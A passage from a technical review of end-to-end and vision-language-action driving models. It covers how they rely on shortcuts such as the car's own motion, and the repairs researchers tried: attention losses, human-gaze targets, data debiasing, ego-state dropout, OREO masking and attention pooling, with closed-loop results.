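None of the changes to the training removed the problem. GRPO slightly lowered the full model's scores. Adding a reward for mentioning the traffic lights, signs and road users actually present taught the models to mention more than 70% of them, but the false sideways speed still moved their plans by 4.42 and 5.77 metres. Training the reasoning before the planning didn't help either.

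Song and colleagues propose two further fixes, neither of which they have tried. The first is to train on examples where the text stays the same and only the images determine the right answer. The second is to pair a scene with text from another drive and penalise the model for producing the plan that fits the text.

### When removing the images matters

*Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports different results from open-loop and closed-loop tests of the same model. The model, Impromptu-VLA, has three billion parameters and receives one front-facing image and text about the car's current state and the past three seconds. The researchers degraded the images in several ways without retraining the model. The open-loop test used nuScenes, and the closed-loop test used NeuroNCAP, which simulates dangerous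 encounters and gives higher scores for safer driving.

| Change to the image | Open-loop path error | Closed-loop safety score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% |
| Replaced with random noise | 0.323 m (+3.9%) | 1.471 (−5.4%) | 73.7% |
| Removed | 0.333 m (+7.1%) | 1.328 (−14.6%) | 79.3% |
| Resolution reduced by 90% | 0.319 m (+2.6%) | 1.066 (−31.5%) | 85.0% |
| Image tokens shuffled in large blocks | 0.325 m (+4.5%) | 1.680 (+8.0%) | 73.1% |

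Removing the camera image has a larger effect in the closed-loop test than in the open-loop test, which alone would suggest that the model hardly needs its camera. The difference comes from the situations in the closed-loop test. In one scenario, a stationary vehicle blocks the path that the original car took. Nothing in the text reveals the vehicle, and a car that carries on as before will hit it. The model began to slow down when it had the image but kept going without it. The DriveMind closed-loop test used ordinary recorded traffic, where carrying on is usually safe, which probably explains why its blind model performed no worse.

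The closed-loop results are uneven, though. Severely reducing the image resolution cut the score by 31.5%, while removing the image altogether cut it by 14.6%, perhaps because a blurred image still shows the road but no longer shows the obstacle. Shuffling large blocks of the image improved the score, which He and colleagues suggest may reflect more cautious driving. Discarding half of the image tokens with a standard method cut the score by 17.4%, but discarding 90% cut it by only 6.4%. Because the results vary this much, the 14.6% loss is weak evidence at best, though the 31.5% loss is stronger.

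The model also collided in more than three quarters of the scenarios even with a clear view. Removing the image raised the collision rate by less than three percentage points, so the model seldom used the image well enough to avoid a crash. He and colleagues tested only this model and didn't try to repair it.

### An obstacle the model detects but still hits

A model can fail to respond to an obstacle because it never detected the obstacle, because it can't produce a suitable plan, or because what it detected has too little influence on the plan. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in Alpamayo-1.5, a VLA model from NVIDIA. Alpamayo writes out its reasoning, then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in small steps. Running it several times therefore gives several possible paths.

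The experiment used pairs of scenes in CARLA that were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. At the six main sites, 58.1% of the sampled paths entered the area of road the obstacle occupied, and at six new sites, 65.0% did.

The model's visual representation, the numbers it computes from the images before combining them with the ego state, nevertheless contained information about the obstacle. Cercola and colleagues trained a simple linear decoder to detect obstacles from these numbers. Its AUC was 0.998, meaning it scores a random scene with an obstacle higher than a random scene without one 99.8% of the time. But at distances of 8 to 12 metres, every scene with an obstacle produced paths that entered the footprint. At 8 metres, the car braked almost to a stop on most paths, but too late.

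The failure persisted in closed loop, even though the car could then correct its plan as it got closer. When Cercola and colleagues placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in 24 reconstructed real scenes, front collisions rose from about one in four drives to about four in five. Stopping would have required gentle braking of no more than 1.4 m/s². They then stopped a vehicle that was already driving ahead in the recording. In 24 scenes where the car had to brake to avoid it, the model slowed by about 2 m/s compared with its normal drive but still hit the vehicle in 13.

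To find out what controlled the plan instead, the researchers removed one input at a time in 120 recorded clips. Removing the car's past motion changed its planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Swapping the written reasoning had the smallest effect. The cameras mattered much more for sideways movement, so a test of steering alone could have missed the fault.

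In another CARLA test, a stopped vehicle was turned sideways across the lane. The share of written analyses that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned driving distance increased slightly, by 0.41 metres.

### Adding the braking during sampling

Cercola and colleagues then tested whether Alpamayo could produce a safe plan if something pushed it towards one. They left its learned values unchanged and added a correction each time it adjusted the path:

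new path = path + (model's adjustment) − η∇E

E is a penalty that grows as the path goes beyond a safe stopping point, ∇E is the direction in which it grows fastest, and η sets the strength of the correction. The safe distance is the distance to the obstacle's centre, minus half the obstacle's length, the distance from the car's reference point to its front, and a margin. If the obstacle's centre is 20 metres away and these three lengths are 2.5, 4 and 1 metres, the car should stop within 12.5 metres. A path that reaches 18 metres gets a penalty, and the correction shortens the path.

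When given the exact position and length of the obstacle, this guidance cut the share of paths entering the footprint from 58.1% to 14.5% at the main sites and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new ones. All the remaining cases at the main sites were at 8 metres, where Cercola and colleagues say there was no longer room to stop, so about a quarter of the original cases there may have been unavoidable. In the 24 closed-loop scenes that required braking, collisions fell from 13 to zero.

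The researchers made this repair and retested it in closed loop, but only in simulation and with information that a real car wouldn't have. An ordinary program that knew exactly where the obstacle was could also brake. The experiment's value is in diagnosing the original failure. An inability to brake can't explain it, because the same path generator can produce a safe stop.

The guidance was also very cautious. In the closed-loop scenes, the median gap to the stopped vehicle was 18 metres. In recorded scenes where most obstacles were cars parked at the kerb and no braking was needed, the guidance still made the planned distance follow the distance to the obstacle. A car driven this way would often stop for parked cars it should pass.

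Cercola and colleagues then replaced the obstacle's exact position with an estimate of its presence and distance from the model's own visual representation. Their best version cut the share of paths entering the footprint at the new CARLA sites from 65.0% to 11.7%, without shortening the plan when the road was clear. It didn't transfer to the reconstructed scenes, whose images look different. After they retrained the estimator on those images, it detected vehicles but still couldn't reliably distinguish a stopped car from one driving ahead, so the guidance might make the car brake for normal traffic if used automatically.

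Senna, a VLA model that chooses its actions in words, showed a similar failure. It decided to slow down or stop in 12% of cases both with and without a stopped vehicle ahead, although it often described the vehicle when there was one.

### How such a model can pass an attention check

Cercola and colleagues didn't use attention maps, but their results show how a map could be falsely reassuring. To write that a stopped car is blocking the lane, a model most likely uses information from the image tokens that show the car. A map drawn for those words could be bright over the car, and a developer might conclude that the model had no blind spot, even though the words have little effect on the planned speed.

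Reading the attention of the path tokens instead is better but not sufficient, because these tokens can give the obstacle a high weight even if the information they take from it hardly changes the plan.

Even a removal test can pass a model like this if the developer checks only whether removing the obstacle changes the plan. Alpamayo slowed down for the stopped vehicle by about 2 m/s, the smallest speed change that Lusvarghi and Gozalvez counted as relevant in PlanT 2.0. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s has 20 metres left. Slowing to 8 m/s would delay the collision by half a second. To stop in time, the car would have to brake steadily at 2.5 m/s². The test therefore has to compare the change in the plan with the change needed to avoid the obstacle.

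## Training the attention directly

If a map shows that a model attends to the wrong place, a developer can train the model to attend elsewhere by adding an attention loss, which is a penalty for attention weights that differ from a chosen target map. The model is then trained to match both the expert's actions and the target map.

### How the attention loss works

The developer first needs a target map for each training image. It marks the regions that ought to matter, and its values sum to 1, as the attention weights do. A common measure of the distance between the two is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

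L_att = Σⱼ Mⱼ log(Mⱼ / Aⱼ)

Here Mⱼ is the target at position j and Aⱼ is the model's attention weight there. The distance is zero when the two maps are identical. Positions with a target of zero add nothing to the sum, but putting weight on them still increases the distance because it leaves less weight for the positions with nonzero targets.

Suppose an image has four regions: a pedestrian, a traffic light, the road surface and a shop front. The target is 0.5 each for the pedestrian and the light, and the model's weights are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. With natural logarithms, the distance is 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.3), or 1.06. If training changes the weights to 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the distance falls to 0.22.

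The full training loss adds this to the driving loss L_act:

L = λ_act L_act + λ_att L_att

Let λ_act be 1 and λ_att be 10, and let L_act be half the steering error plus half the acceleration error, with both controls on a scale from −1 to 1. If the errors are 0.04 and 0.10, the driving term is 0.07, while the attention term falls from 10.6 to 2.2 in the example. With these weights, reducing the map distance by 0.01 lowers the total loss as much as reducing the driving loss by 0.1. If λ_att is too high, the model may produce a good attention map but drive poorly. If it is too low, the penalty has no effect.

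### Right for the right reasons

The idea of penalising a model's explanation comes from outside driving. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained classifiers with a penalty on their gradients. For one training example, the penalty is

λ₁ Σ_d (A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σₖ log ŷₖ)²

where x_d is input number d, ŷₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and A_d is 1 if a person has marked the input as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The penalty specifies only what should not matter. Relevant inputs can have small gradients too, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

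In one experiment, Ross and colleagues added a grey square to a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. In the training images the shade of the square depended on the digit, and in the test images it was random. The network scored 99.6% in training but 55% on the test, compared with 96% on digits without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, the test score returned to the level for ordinary digits.

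Another experiment combined measurements of flowers with measurements of tumours, so that either set could identify the class. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test data. After training with a penalty on those measurements, accuracy was almost the same with and without them. This removal test shows that the penalty changed what the model used.

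The penalty's weight is hard to choose, because a model that uses the spurious cue will score better on held-out data that contains the same cue. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing the weight until the two loss terms are of similar size. For cues that nobody has identified, they train a series of models and penalise each one for using the inputs that earlier models relied on most. An expert then chooses one. This recovered the normal score on the digits after one repetition, but for a driving model every repetition would mean another full training run.

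Their argument that constraining an explanation changes a model's behaviour depends on the explanation describing that behaviour faithfully. A gradient does this for small changes to the input, but an attention weight is not guaranteed to.

### Guiding the attention of CIL++

*Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (Porres, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) applies an attention loss to CIL++, an imitation-learning model that drives from three forward-facing cameras. A convolutional network turns each image into a grid of tokens, and the model adds the car's speed and a navigation command to them. The tokens pass through four transformer layers with four attention heads each. CIL++ averages the final tokens into one list of numbers, and a small network computes steering and acceleration from that list.

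The target maps come from the CARLA simulator, which supplies the class and distance of everything in view. They mark vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders, up to 20 metres away in towns with single-lane roads and 40 metres elsewhere. The attention loss compares these maps with the last layer's attention, averaged over the heads and over the tokens that receive information.

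Outside a simulator, a developer would have to get these labels from another network, which would make mistakes. Porres and colleagues therefore made a second set of targets with irregular blobs of noise and extra damage to large objects such as cars. Both kinds of target are needed only during training.

They tried values of λ_att from 0.1 to 10 and chose 10, after finding that higher weights improved the success rate by up to 47 percentage points over training without the loss. Since 10 was the highest value they tried, the best value may be higher.

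For the main tests, Porres and colleagues trained the model on up to 14 hours of driving in one CARLA town and tested it in another, in weather that was not in the training data. A collision ended the drive. With two hours of training data, the original CIL++ completed no routes, and with four hours it completed 16%. With four hours and the attention loss, it completed 65%, more than the original completed with all 14 hours. In a poster on the same work, they estimate that the loss cuts the data needed for the same quality of driving to about a quarter.

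The table gives results for 14 hours of data, with standard deviations over three runs. It includes two other ways of using the maps, both of which need a second network to predict the maps while the car is driving.

| Model | Routes completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Original CIL++ | 41.3% ± 8.1 | 60.5 ± 4.6 |
| Map added as an extra image channel | 42.0% ± 7.2 | 59.3 ± 5.5 |
| Image multiplied by the map | 66.0% ± 9.2 | 77.3 ± 6.9 |
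| Attention loss, perfect targets | 79.3% ± 13.0 | 85.7 ± 7.8 |
| Attention loss, noisy targets | 71.3% ± 6.1 | 80.4 ± 6.9 |

The difference between perfect and noisy targets is within the variation between runs, and both did much better than the original.

With 55 hours of data from several towns, the attention loss raised the share of routes completed only slightly, from 70.0% to 73.3%. But it raised the driving score from 36.5 to 58.2, because the car committed fewer infractions. It is unclear whether the test town was among the training towns.

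Training with the loss changed the maps a great deal. The original model's maps were unreadable even when it drove well. In one scene where a pedestrian stepped out, both versions braked correctly, but only the version trained with the loss had a map that highlighted recognisable objects.

### A better map without a better model

The model in the pedestrian scene braked correctly with an unreadable map, so a model may also be able to drive badly with a sensible one. A penalty on the map could then improve the map without changing what information the model uses to drive.

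In a single attention step, a region's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by its value. Suppose the attention loss lowers the weight on a shop front from 0.4 to 0.04, and the network learns to make the values of shop fronts ten times as large. The shop front then contributes as much as before, even though the attention map shows little weight on it. The driving loss doesn't prevent this as long as the shop front predicts the right action in the training data.

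In CIL++, the same information can also reach the steering by other routes. A token keeps most of its information when it passes through a layer, and the model averages all the final tokens, so the shop front's own token can affect the steering even if no other token attends to it. The three earlier layers, where the loss isn't applied, can also mix information about the shop front into the pedestrian's token. The loss can't correct a shortcut based on the car's speed, because the target map doesn't include speed.

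The closed-loop results partly address this objection. When Porres and colleagues retested the driving, the share of completed routes rose from 16% to 65%, which a change to the map alone would not have caused. The experiment with multiplied images darkened everything outside the predicted map, so the model had to drive without it, and the driving also improved. Ignoring the rest of the scene therefore seems to help in these towns.

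It is still uncertain why the attention loss worked. The targets mark which pixels belong to vehicles, lights and kerbs, and learning to recognise these may improve the network's driving whatever its attention does. Porres and colleagues do not report training CIL++ to label the same objects as a side task, with no penalty on attention. Comparing the driving of that model could separate the effect of recognising objects from the effect of changing attention. They also do not report a removal test on the model before and after training with the loss, which would show whether it had stopped using a particular cue.

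The target also reflects its designer's view of what matters, so training on it could fix one blind spot and create another. The maps for CIL++ weight every marked pixel equally, so a parked lorry that covers 40 grid positions gets 20 times the target weight of a pedestrian who covers two. In the single-lane towns, the maps leave out everything beyond 20 metres, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in about a second and a half. They also leave out cones, debris and animals, so the loss penalises attention to them.

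### Human gaze as the target

Drivers' recorded gaze can replace the designer's list, although people don't always look at what they use. Makrigiorgos, Shafti and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt in *Human Visual Attention Prediction Boosts Learning & Performance of Autonomous Driving Agents*. They recorded people driving in CARLA with a virtual-reality headset, trained a network to predict their gaze, and used the predictions to mask camera images. Their best driving model processed the raw and masked images side by side. Its error in predicting an expert's controls was 25.5% lower than that of a model given only raw images. This is an open-loop result, and the better model's second set of convolutional layers may account for some of the gain.

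In *AEGIS*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used human gaze in an attention loss and tested the driving in closed loop. They recorded the gaze of 20 people in six hazardous CARLA scenarios and trained a network to predict where most of them would look. This evens out individual habits, such as one participant's habit of looking mainly at the roadside fence.

Their driving model learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving rewards or penalties, instead of copying an expert. It controls only the accelerator and brake. Its input is an image in which the simulator has already labelled every object. The attention loss applies only to the first 500 training steps, after which the model's attention can move away from the human pattern. In the left-turn scenario, 33.5% of the model's final attention was on cars, compared with 22.0% of the predicted human gaze.

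In an unfamiliar town, the model trained with gaze succeeded in 62% of car-following trials, compared with 18% for the same model without the attention loss. For left turns, the figures were 65% and 33%. Zhuang and colleagues trained five copies of each model, and results varied widely between copies.

The left turns are more informative because both models had succeeded 71% of the time in the town where they trained. One would expect a shortcut to cause a large drop in a new town. In the training town, the unguided model attended to the pavement instead of the oncoming cars, and Zhuang and colleagues conclude that it was basing its turns on the pavement. They didn't test this by removing or changing the pavement.

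They also tested whether the content of the target matters, using four scenarios in which other vehicles hide a pedestrian or a car. In some versions, they replaced the predicted gaze with random maps or with class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM.

| Target of the attention loss | Average success over the four scenarios |
|---|---|
| No attention loss | 56% |
| Random maps | 51% |
| Class activation maps | 72% |
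| Predicted human gaze | 75% |

Random targets didn't help at all. They should have worked as well as sensible ones if the map had no connection with the driving, so this is the best evidence in a driving task that training the attention changes more than the map. Class activation maps did nearly as well as human gaze, so the benefit doesn't depend on having human data.

Human-like attention did not always prevent a crash. On one bend, the guided model's attention stayed on the far corner, perhaps because oncoming traffic could appear there, and the car hit the vehicle ahead.

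Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, apply a similar penalty to imitation learning, with the aim of preventing causal confusion. They recorded the gaze of people during 71 minutes of driving in CARLA. For each image they built a mask from the gaze at that moment and, more faintly, just before and after it, since drivers remember what they have seen and tend to look next at what is about to matter. The training loss is

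L = L_BC + λ × (average squared difference between activation map and gaze mask)

where L_BC is the ordinary imitation loss and the activation map comes from the last convolutional layer. In CARLA, on the Bench2Drive routes, the improvement over plain imitation was 76% larger than that of the next best method. If the other method had added 10 points, for example, this one would have added 17.6.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also used Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen, a spurious cue that de Haan and colleagues had introduced. In these games, their method's gain over plain imitation was 179% larger than the next best method's. This tests the objection more directly than ordinary driving does, because a model that had a better attention map but kept repeating its last action would play badly.

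They also prove that a model will ignore spurious cues if the expert's gaze doesn't depend on those cues and the model's visual features can be reconstructed from the gaze map alone. They accept that neither condition holds in practice. Experts get distracted, and a model needs more information to drive than the gaze map contains. The proof doesn't rule out spurious cues in that extra information.

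### Attention without a target map

Other researchers have tried to train attention without a target, so that no designer has to specify what matters. *End-to-End Visual Autonomous Parking via Control-Aided Attention* (2025) presents a parking model that learns its attention from the gradients of its own control outputs. These gradients are large where a small change in the visual features would alter the controls. In the examples shown, the attention concentrates around the parking space. If a model already steers by a spurious cue, the gradients will be large there too, so this training could reinforce its attention to that cue.

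Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, instead train the visual features to differ from one another. They started with TCP, an imitation-learning model that drives from a single front camera. In such a network, many filters may respond to the same part of the image. For each filter, the researchers convert the responses into shares s that sum to 1 over the image, and scale them down if the filter responds weakly overall. The added loss is

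L_div = −Σᵢⱼ max(s¹ᵢⱼ, s²ᵢⱼ, …)

If two equally strong filters both have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 at four image positions, adding the largest share at each position gives 1.0. If the second filter's peak moves to the second position, the sum rises to 1.6. The loss falls from −1.0 to −1.6, so training favours filters that respond in different places.

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn retested the driving in closed loop on two sets of CARLA routes. A higher infraction score means fewer or less serious infractions.

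| Routes and model | Driving score | Route completion | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAV routes, TCP | 53.1 | 88.4% | 0.60 |
| LAV routes, with diversity loss | 61.9 | 98.4% | 0.63 |
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0, TCP | 58.6 | 83.1% | 0.69 |
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0, with diversity loss | 70.7 | 95.6% | 0.75 |

On the LAV routes, red-light infractions fell from 0.04 to 0.01 per kilometre, but stop-sign infractions rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn explain that the original TCP drives slowly and hesitantly, so it is more often slow enough by chance when it reaches a stop marking on the road.

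The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. The TCP scores in the table come from Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's reproduction. The gain is less than two points over the leaderboard score of 69 that TCP's developers reported, though another team's reproduction reached only 48. The improvement also depends on the weight of the loss. Four of the six weights tested on the LAV routes gave a lower driving score than TCP without the loss. The leaderboard result is stronger evidence than the LAV results because the leaderboard's routes are secret, so nobody can tune a model to them.

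Mirzaie and Rosenhahn link the safer driving to better saliency maps. In each of four towns, the bright regions covered 27% to 33% of the area of pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights, compared with 6% to 9% before. However, only about 1% to 2% of the bright area lay on these objects, both before and after. Since coverage more than tripled while that share stayed about the same, the bright area must have grown roughly as much. Its overlap with the road surface also rose, from at most 0.02 to at least 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new maps therefore cover more of the hazards mainly because their bright regions are larger.

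The maps and the driving changed together, but this doesn't show that one change caused the other. The diversity loss may simply have produced richer features. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn don't report a removal test that would show whether the model now uses the objects its maps cover.

### Making the model name what it attends to

For VLA models, developers can put the target into the written reasoning instead of the attention weights. In *FocusDrive*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe the most important object, point to its location in the image, and then write a driving plan and a path. Automated screening of the NAVSIM training scenes proposed risky situations and objects, and a person then chose one object and marked its position.

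To point to the object, the model generates a special token that refers to one patch of the image. Training penalizes a wrong patch as much as a wrong word. That patch's visual features then become part of the input for everything the model generates next. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewards completions whose paths score well on NAVSIM.

Liu and colleagues report better planning on NAVSIM, which is not a closed-loop test, than with reasoning in text alone. A version of the objection to attention losses applies here, because a model can point to the right pedestrian and still plan its path from something else. Researchers could test for this with a swap like the one Cercola and colleagues made in Alpamayo's reasoning, by replacing the reference to the pedestrian with a reference to an empty patch of road and measuring how far the planned path moves.

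## Repairing the data, inputs and architecture

A developer can also change the training recordings, the inputs or the layers that connect inputs to outputs, without constraining the attention weights. Any of these can encourage the model to learn a shortcut, and researchers have tried repairs to each.

### Mirrored roads for left-hand traffic

A steering model trained in the United States has seen only roads where cars keep to the right. Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, adapted PilotNet to Australian highways, where cars keep to the left. They knew about the mismatch from the traffic rules, so they didn't need saliency maps to find it. They used the maps to compare the networks before and after adapting them.

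To repair the network, the researchers first trained it on the American images, flipped horizontally so that the traffic appeared on the left. They then fine-tuned it, or continued training it, on a smaller set of Australian images. They chose 30,000 frames with varied steering from about five hours of Australian highway video, so that long straight stretches wouldn't dominate.

They computed the maps with integrated gradients and measured how much of the saliency fell to the left of the lane, inside it and to the right. The table shows the results on Australian roads, with errors given as mean squared errors in steering angle.

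| Training | PilotNet error | Saliency left / lane / right | ResNet error |
|---|---|---|---|
| American images | 343.59 | 25% / 42% / 33% | 359.57 |
| Mirrored American images | 930.03 | 75% / 21% / 4% | 824.27 |
| American, then Australian | 4.17 | 41% / 48% / 10% | 4.18 |
| Mirrored, then Australian | 3.51 | 53% / 27% / 19% | 3.88 |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the improvement. If the angles are in degrees, as in Mehraban and colleagues' plots, PilotNet's typical error fell from 18.5 degrees to 2.04 with ordinary pretraining and to 1.87 with mirrored pretraining. Mirroring therefore reduced the squared error by 16%, but the typical error by only 0.17 degrees. The study doesn't include a network trained on Australian images alone, so it is unclear how much the American data helped.

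The network trained only on mirrored images had the most saliency on the left and the worst steering, so a shift of attention to the left doesn't prove that a network has adapted. Mehraban's team blame mirrored signs and lettering, but a simpler cause may be that the steering angles weren't flipped with the images. Mirroring turns a left bend into a right bend, so the angle's sign must change too, but their description mentions flipping only the images. Unchanged angles would teach the network to steer the wrong way, which would fit the negative correlation between its predictions and the real steering (−0.47 for PilotNet and −0.55 for ResNet).

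Even the best PilotNet had a correlation of only 0.44. All of these tests were on highways and open-loop, so none of the networks drove a car.

### Biases in the expert's driving

In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) looked for weaknesses in CARLA training data without using attention maps. They analysed the recordings, changed one aspect at a time, retrained the model and tested it in closed loop. The model, TransFuser++, drives using a camera and a laser scanner (lidar) and learns by copying PDM-Lite, the programmed expert PlanT 2.0 also learned from.

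The expert driver, PDM-Lite, gets every pedestrian's position from the simulator, so it slows down for people who are still hidden behind parked cars. Its recordings therefore show it braking for pedestrians who barely appear in the camera image. The researchers adjusted the expert to brake later and more sharply, stopping about 4 metres from a clearly visible pedestrian. Models trained on the new recordings hit pedestrians about a quarter as often, although the expert's own collision rate didn't change.

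Another bias came from the training loss. TransFuser++ chooses its target speed from eight classes. Developers often give common classes less weight so that the model doesn't neglect rare ones. Zero speed, the most common class, had a weight of 0.29, and 16 m/s had a weight of 4.76, so an error on a braking frame counted about a sixteenth as much as one on a 16 m/s frame. Many of those braking frames show the car waiting at a red light, but others show it slowing for a pedestrian or a stop sign. When Zimmerlin and colleagues removed the weights, the driving score rose from 82 to 85 on 400 short routes in an unfamiliar town.

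They also tried discarding repetitive frames. They kept every frame in which the target speed changed by more than 0.1 m/s or the direction of the path changed by more than 0.5 degrees, and a random 14% of the rest. This removed 49% of the data. On CARLA's secret test routes, the model scored 5.6 with the filter and 5.2 without it, but scores for repeated submissions of identical models differed by more than 1 point. The filter did no visible harm, but the difference is too small to show an improvement. The filter also didn't shorten training, because the researchers doubled the number of passes through the smaller dataset.

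Some failures remained. At night, the model hit a pedestrian who became visible only in the headlights. The expert would have braked earlier, so the recordings contained no examples of braking at the last moment.

In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) went further by limiting PDM-Lite to information that the model could also obtain. Their expert ignores road users outside the camera's view, drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming traffic at junctions. In closed-loop tests with the same model and amount of data, the driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes about 2 km long, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive.

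A developer can change a programmed expert and record everything again, but can only select different drivers or moments when using recordings of human drivers.

### Hiding the car's own motion during training

The data repairs leave the model's inputs unchanged. When the spurious cue is the ego state, a developer can instead hide that input during part of training.

In *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) diagnosed the problem by training planners with different inputs about the car's own state. They used nuPlan, where the planner receives a map and a list of surrounding objects. They also ran a perturbation test on one left turn. When they increased only the car's steering angle, from 0.15 to 0.5 radians (about 9 to 29 degrees), the planned path ran off the road.

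One repair, the state dropout encoder, turns each part of the ego state into a separate token, and an attention layer combines them. During training, the encoder randomly drops the tokens for speed, acceleration and steering angle, but never those for position and heading. The planner can't rely on the dropped values, so it also has to learn from the road and the traffic. All the tokens are available when the car drives.

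The table gives scores out of 100 on ordinary scenarios. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths in one closed-loop test and reacted to the car in the other.

| Ego inputs | Open loop | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90.28 | 61.02 | 59.85 |
| Position and heading only | 81.13 | 85.99 | 79.38 |
| Full current state | 88.55 | 83.19 | 74.79 |
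| Full current state, with dropout | 87.07 | 86.48 | 80.59 |

The planner given past motion had the best open-loop score but drove by far the worst. Dropout improved driving in both closed-loop tests and lowered the open-loop score by 1.5 points. A planner that never received speed, acceleration or steering angle drove almost as well as the one with dropout, and did slightly better on a set of harder scenarios with reacting traffic, scoring 63.14 to 61.70. The main advantage of dropout over removing these inputs altogether is more accurate prediction.

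The repair also depends on how the developer prepares the data. Cheng and colleagues added recovery examples by randomly shifting the car's starting state, then recalculated all coordinates from its new position. In tests with recorded traffic, the planner with dropout scored 86.48 when they used these steps and 77.28 when they didn't.

The ego state isn't always harmful. *DriveMLP* (2026) reports closed-loop nuPlan scores for one small network trained in two ways. Adding the ego state lowered the score slightly with imitation learning, from 54.90 to 53.64, but raised it from 78.79 to 90.38 with closed-loop reinforcement learning. Closed-loop training exposes the network to the consequences of relying too heavily on the car's own speed, so hiding the speed would remove useful information.

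### Hiding whole objects

A spurious cue that is part of a camera image can't be removed by dropping a separate input. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) presents OREO, a method that hides parts of the image without requiring anyone to identify the cue. The researchers demonstrated the underlying problem in the game Pong by masking the score display. A network trained on the full screen then played poorly, so it had been using the score to choose its moves.

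OREO works in three steps:

1. Train a separate network to compress each image into a grid of codes from a list of 512, and to reconstruct the image from them. Parts of the image that look alike tend to get the same code.
2. For each training image, select each code with a probability of 0.5. Set the driving network's features to zero wherever a selected code occurs.
3. Double the remaining features, to make up for the missing ones, and train the network to copy the expert's action.

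OREO tends to hide a whole car, whereas ordinary dropout switches off individual features at random, which leaves enough of the car for the network to recognise it.

The researchers trained on 150 daytime demonstrations, then retested the driving in closed loop in CARLA. The table shows the share of routes completed successfully, averaged over four runs.

| Task | Plain imitation | Ordinary dropout | OREO |
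|---|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 75.0% | 82.0% | 87.0% |
| One turn | 43.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% |
| Navigation | 16.9% | 30.4% | 35.7% |
| Navigation with moving obstacles | 18.0% | 26.0% | 30.0% |

Ordinary dropout, which needs no codes, accounts for more than half of the gain in every task. On the navigation task, the difference between dropout and OREO is well within the variation between runs. OREO was more clearly useful on 27 Atari games with the previous action displayed on the screen, where it averaged 105.6% of a human player's score, compared with 79.0% for ordinary dropout and 73.2% for plain imitation.

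Training with OREO took six hours instead of three because of the extra network. In the driving game Enduro, activation maps from the network trained without OREO were bright only around the player's car and the scoreboard, while OREO's maps were also bright around approaching cars. The researchers drew these maps to explain the improvement, after they had designed the repair.

OREO doesn't distinguish causes from spurious cues. If pedestrians in the recordings appear only at zebra crossings, hiding a pedestrian leaves the stripes as the only clue that the expert will brake. The network may then learn to brake for either one. This is safer than braking only for the stripes, but the car would still slow down at empty crossings.

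### How the layers can favour a shortcut

Sometimes a network contains the right information but its design makes a shortcut easier to use. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) reports an example in models that receive a target point, a position in the middle of the lane that is on average about 30 metres further along the route.

Models trained by imitation usually drift off course as small errors build up, but the researchers unexpectedly found that models with target points rarely did. TransFuser, the predecessor of TransFuser++, completed 84% of its routes on average when trained with target points and 56% when trained with commands such as "turn right" instead. When the researchers forced cars out of their lanes, the planned paths led straight to the nearest target point.

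This shortcut helps when the point is close, because it brings the car back to the middle of the lane. If the point lies around a corner, the car cuts the corner and enters the opposing lane. In one such scene, TransFuser's prediction of the road layout was quite accurate, yet its planned path didn't follow the road.

Jaeger and colleagues suspected the pooling step between the layers that process the scene and those that plan the path. TransFuser averages an 8 by 8 grid of features into a single list of numbers, which can erase information about position, so a kerb on the left may produce the same average as an identical kerb on the right. The target point, by contrast, reaches the planning layers as exact coordinates.

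They replaced the average with attention pooling. The planning layers compute weights over the 64 grid positions, and each position keeps a code for its location. They then added training images from a camera shifted and turned at random, and corrected the path to match. The closed-loop tests used two CARLA towns that were not in the training data.

| Version | Driving score | Route completion | Collisions with fixed objects per km |
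|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 39 ± 9 | 84% | 1.04 |
| Attention pooling | 43 ± 6 | 93% | 0.55 |
| Attention pooling and shifted images | 49 ± 8 | 90% | 0.10 |

The driving scores vary too much between training runs to prove much about the pooling. Collisions with fixed objects are better evidence, since these objects stand outside the lanes in CARLA and a car has to leave its lane to hit one. The finished TransFuser++, which includes several other changes, is only slightly slower, taking 50 milliseconds per frame instead of 44.

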